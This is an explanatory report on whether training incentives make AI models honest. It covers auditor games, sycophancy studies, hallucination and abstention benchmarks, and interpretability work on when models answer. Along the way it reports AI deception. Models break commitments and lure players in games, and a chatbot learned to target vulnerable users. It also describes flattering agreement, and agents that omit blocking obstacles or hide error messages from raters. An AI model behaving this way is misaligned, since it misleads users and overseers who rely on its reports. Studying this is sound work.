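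Raising the solver's penalty from 3 points to 9 leaves the share of bad answers at 20%, and the auditor checks only 10% of answers. The harsher penalty deters the solver at first, but the auditor then has less to catch and checks less often, so bad answers become worthwhile again. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 5 points to 10, however, increases the share of good answers to 90%.

Models in training may not settle at this equilibrium, because it isn't generally stable. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a program to change the rewards during training. They tested this on two copies of a small coding model. The first wrote a program or abstained, and the second could write a test to expose a bug. The share of tasks on which the first copy submitted an incorrect program fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with changing rewards, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards.

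They ran each version only once, and part of the improvement came from answering less often. On a separate set of programming tasks, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted fewer incorrect programs than one trained with a fixed reward for correctness (57% versus 84%), but it solved fewer tasks because it abstained much more.

### Do models and companies behave like the players?

These arguments assume that either the model or the company behind it is choosing the best strategy. Agarwal and colleagues assume less, because they use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Such an incentive can lead a model trained on users' ratings to mislead people without planning to, as happened when Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target vulnerable users.

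Even so, training doesn't necessarily find the best strategy. The Meta chatbot trained to earn hearts learned to say goodbye more often, which is a poor way to maximise engagement.

Tests of current models in games are also evidence against treating them all as strategic maximisers. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one player knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or lure them into it. Models in that role behaved deceptively in between 6% of games (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 100% (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6). The rates differed widely even between models from the same company, but these differences had little effect on the outcomes of the games.

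A model's honesty in one game is also a poor guide to its honesty in another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that every model it tested ranged from almost never breaking its commitments to almost always breaking them, depending on the game. Before breaking a commitment, models had usually written in a private plan that they intended to do so, so this was often deliberate in at least that sense. But deception didn't always benefit the agents. In one game, GPT and Llama agents both broke their commitments more than 96% of the time, yet the GPT agents earned only 2.00 points on average, compared with 2.99 for the Llama agents.

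Companies could more plausibly maximise user retention than chatbots could, because companies can measure how many users return and choose which model to release. Many of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns* believed that OpenAI had made its chatbot agreeable to keep them engaged, but their belief is not evidence of what the company intended.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages, each from a user leaning towards a particular decision, to 54 models from eight companies. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. However, sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024, and all the models were much less sycophantic than a version the researchers made by adding one instruction to the prompt. Companies could therefore easily make their chatbots more sycophantic, but haven't done so. They may still be maximising engagement,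 because users didn't prefer the more sycophantic version.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that a sycophantic chatbot must leave its users worse off. In an experiment with 1,500 people, the ordinary chatbot favoured whatever they were already inclined to do, but talking to it still made their decisions less extreme on average. It also made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version had no significant effect on how extreme decisions were. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery, but warn that this may not hold for decisions closely tied to a person's identity or ego.

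## How far can training reduce false statements?

Whether a chatbot's information does its users more good than harm also depends on how much of it is false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that commercial models with similar knowledge differ greatly in this. This October 2026 version of the company's factual recall test has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which models have to answer without searching the web.

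The test's accuracy figure is the share of all questions a model gets right, while its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model doesn't get right, including partial answers and abstentions. So a model that gets 90 questions in 100 right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%. Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score (right answers minus wrong ones) are enough to work out the share of all questions a model gets wrong, which is probably what most people would mean by its error rate.

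| Model and version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, original test | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original test | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5, original test | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original test | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

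(Some of these percentages are calculated from rounded figures, so they may be off by a point.)

The clearest comparison is between the two older Gemini models, which Artificial Analysis compared in March 2026. They answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions and the newer model to only 22%. Limited knowledge therefore can't explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, because the newer model knew no more and avoided nearly half of them. In the newer test, Claude Fable 5.1 knew more than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers.

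Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in early November 2026, at 4%. The rate excludes questions the model got right, so it gave wrong answers to less than 4% of all the questions. This is consistent with the singleton-rate theorem, which sets a minimum error rate only for models that abstain about as rarely as the people who wrote their training text. But these results disprove the claim that every language model must give wrong answers to a large share of hard factual questions.

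The best models have also improved quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in November 2025 with a net score of 4.8, answered about 31% of the questions wrong. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54. The questions changed in between, but Artificial Analysis removed ones that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones.

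### Newer models don't always guess less

In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its accuracy also rose by 4 points, so it didn't lower its hallucination rate just by declining questions that the older model could answer.

Anthropic's models moved in the other direction that summer. Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes to answering more often when uncertain. With Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed the same.

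A model can also have a low hallucination rate despite low accuracy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) observes that accuracy on this test rises strongly with size among open-weight models. A model this small therefore probably abstains on most questions because it can answer few of them.

Developers' own figures are harder to compare. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About three hours later, the same page listed 2% and 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance, but it kept changing the hallucination figure afterwards. The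 first pair implies that Astra hallucinated about 66% less than Sol, and the second about 79% less.

The same model can have a rate of 2% on one measure and 51% on another if the rates are calculated over different sets of questions. If a model gets 96 questions in 100 right, gets 2 wrong and abstains on 2, it is wrong on 2% of all the questions but on half of those it fails to get right. Artificial Analysis also chooses difficult questions and doesn't allow search. Both sources show a change in the same direction.

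### Right answers lost to caution

Gemini 4 Carbon left about 37% of the questions without a full answer. We can't tell from the test how many of these it would have got right, because the test can't distinguish sensible abstentions from overcautious ones. GPT-5-mini lost few correct answers by abstaining on SimpleQA, but other models may lose many more.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured this loss in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. They told the model how confident it should be before answering, either 65% or 85%, and set the penalty for errors to match. At 65%, a right answer earned 0.35 points, a wrong one lost 0.65 and an abstention scored zero. At 85%, a right answer earned 0.15 points and a wrong one lost 0.85.

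The researchers tried two ways of getting the model to abstain. The first used four variants of reinforcement learning with this kind of score as the reward. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers to predict which were correct. The selector then withheld any answer whose predicted chance of being correct was below the threshold. A version of this filter that needed less compute asked the original model whether its own answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability to match the model's past accuracy.

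All the training used trivia questions from TriviaQA. The researchers tested the results on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from another dataset, NQ-Open. The table gives the numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: right | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
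| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Filter using the model's own judgement | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Filter using the trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, the selector removed 30 of the original model's 34 wrong answers, but also 19 of its 45 right ones. This clearly improved the model's score under the scoring rule. The selector also let through 11 more right answers than the filter that needs less compute, without letting through any more wrong ones.

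It did much worse on questions from the other dataset, NQ-Open. When it required 85% confidence, 89% of the answers it gave on TriviaQA were right, which met the requirement, but only 66% were right on NQ-Open. Its average score on NQ-Open was slightly below zero, so it would have done better to abstain on every question. A developer could therefore measure a low error rate on familiar questions and find a much higher one after release.

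The grading program accepted an answer only if it matched the answer key exactly, so all the error rates look worse than they are. A person checked 150 of the replies with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of the 62 answers the program had marked wrong were right. The sample wasn't random, so this isn't an estimate of how often the program was mistaken. After the researchers corrected these marks, the selector still did better on TriviaQA than the filter that needs less computation.

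The reinforcement learning experiments were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues tested whether larger groups of replies, more varied thresholds or a reward that followed the stated threshold would help. Each had a positive effect on average, but the effect was negative in some repetitions of the same training.

One difficulty is that training, as in *KARL*, compares each reply with others to the same question. If all eight replies in a group name an answer, a higher penalty lowers all their rewards equally, and a right answer still earns exactly 1 point more than a wrong one. The penalty therefore affects what the model learns only when at least one reply abstains.

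These experiments used one model and 504 training questions for each run of reinforcement learning, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, so reinforcement learning might still be able to teach abstention. In an earlier round of the same project, which used three models, penalising errors gave better results than a binary reward in every case, although the researchers judged both by a score that penalises errors.

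### How a model comes to answer or abstain

A model might answer a question it should decline because it has no internal signal that the question is unanswerable, or because it has one that influences the reply too little. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which was missing. Each set also included answerable questions.

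Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it scores every word it could write. The researchers took the highest score of any word that would begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer rather than abstain, and the sign of the margin matched what the models did 97.6% of the time. For one unanswerable question, the margin in a small Qwen model was 3.25, so the highest-scoring answering word was about 26 times as probable as the highest-scoring abstaining word.

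On average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. But if one picks an answerable and an unanswerable question at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time. This is further evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that a transformer has no access to what it does or doesn't know, at least where the question or the supplied text contains a clue.

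The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produce the margin. They gave each part a dial and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they added pressure to turn every part on, and in another to turn every part off. The parts that resisted this pressure made up about 5% of the network in a typical model. Those that push the model towards answering tend to come early in the network, while those that push it towards abstaining come late and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

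To test this account, Nguyen and colleagues amplified each group of parts up to three times:

- Amplifying the parts that favour abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%.
- Amplifying the parts that favour answering had the opposite effect. Answers to unanswerable questions rose to 41.8%, and abstentions on answerable ones fell to 21.0%.

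At much higher settings, the second group could almost eliminate abstention on answerable questions, but the first group could not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones, even at 1,000 times its normal strength.

Removing the parts that supposedly favour answering should make a model abstain more, but it mostly had the opposite effect. Switches from abstaining to answering were much more common (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also carry most of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. That may be right, but it would mean that the picture of two opposing groups is too simple.

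They also trained a small network to read the activity of these parts and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models on their own, and abstentions on answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. False answers fell less. If half of the questions were answerable, as the models' original figures imply, answers to unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to about 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer abstentions on answerable questions. The small network also helped on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on, by 6.9 points on average.

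The study covers only unanswerable questions. A question about a stranger's birthday is different, because it has an answer and nothing in its wording shows that the model hasn't learned it. The study also tested only post-trained models, so it can't show whether pretraining creates the tendency to answer and later training adds the weaker tendency to abstain, though that is a natural guess.

### What search adds

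A model that can search can look up a fact it has forgotten or never learned, such as a person's birthday, instead of guessing or abstaining, as long as someone has published it. Search therefore helps with arbitrary facts that a model can't work out, but several kinds of error remain.

A model with a search tool may search for the wrong thing. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test of recall, it argued that models still need knowledge of their own to know what to search for. For example, a programmer who asks about "MCP" probably means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that misreads the abbreviation may find accurate pages about the wrong subject. Similarly, a search for a person's birthday may return the birthday of someone else with the same name.

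The search may also return a document that doesn't contain the answer. Two of the three kinds of question in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* test this situation, and the models still often answered. Always supplying a document could make such answers more common, if the model treats the document's presence as a sign that it contains the answer.

Even with the right document, a model can misread it or add something to it. In a test called GDP.pdf, models receive the full text of long professional documents and have to complete a task based on them. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement of the task in only 31% of attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. A model can score this low while meeting most requirements, because each task has about 13 of them. If success on each were independent, a model that met 91% of them would get everything right about 30% of the time. A missed requirement can also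 be an omission rather than a false statement.

Legal work is a clearer case, because an invented detail can ruin an otherwise good document. Artificial Analysis now runs a legal test in which judges check each piece of work against the files the model received. If a piece contains a single material hallucination, its score is zero, even if it meets every other requirement.

Some sources are wrong, and some facts, such as a birthday nobody has published, are in no source. If a search finds nothing, whether the model abstains still depends on its training.

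### Leaving out the bad news

Tests of factual questions also miss some failures in longer tasks, where a model can mislead people by leaving things out. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two of its alignment tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most of the other tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

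A model that hands over a finished report without mentioning the missing file may not have written any false sentences. It would then get a perfect score on a test that counts wrong answers, and being more willing to say "I don't know" wouldn't necessarily help, since nobody has asked about the file. The omission is much like that of the assistant in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which hides error messages from its rater, although OpenAI's result doesn't show that the same incentive caused both. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions substantially less common.
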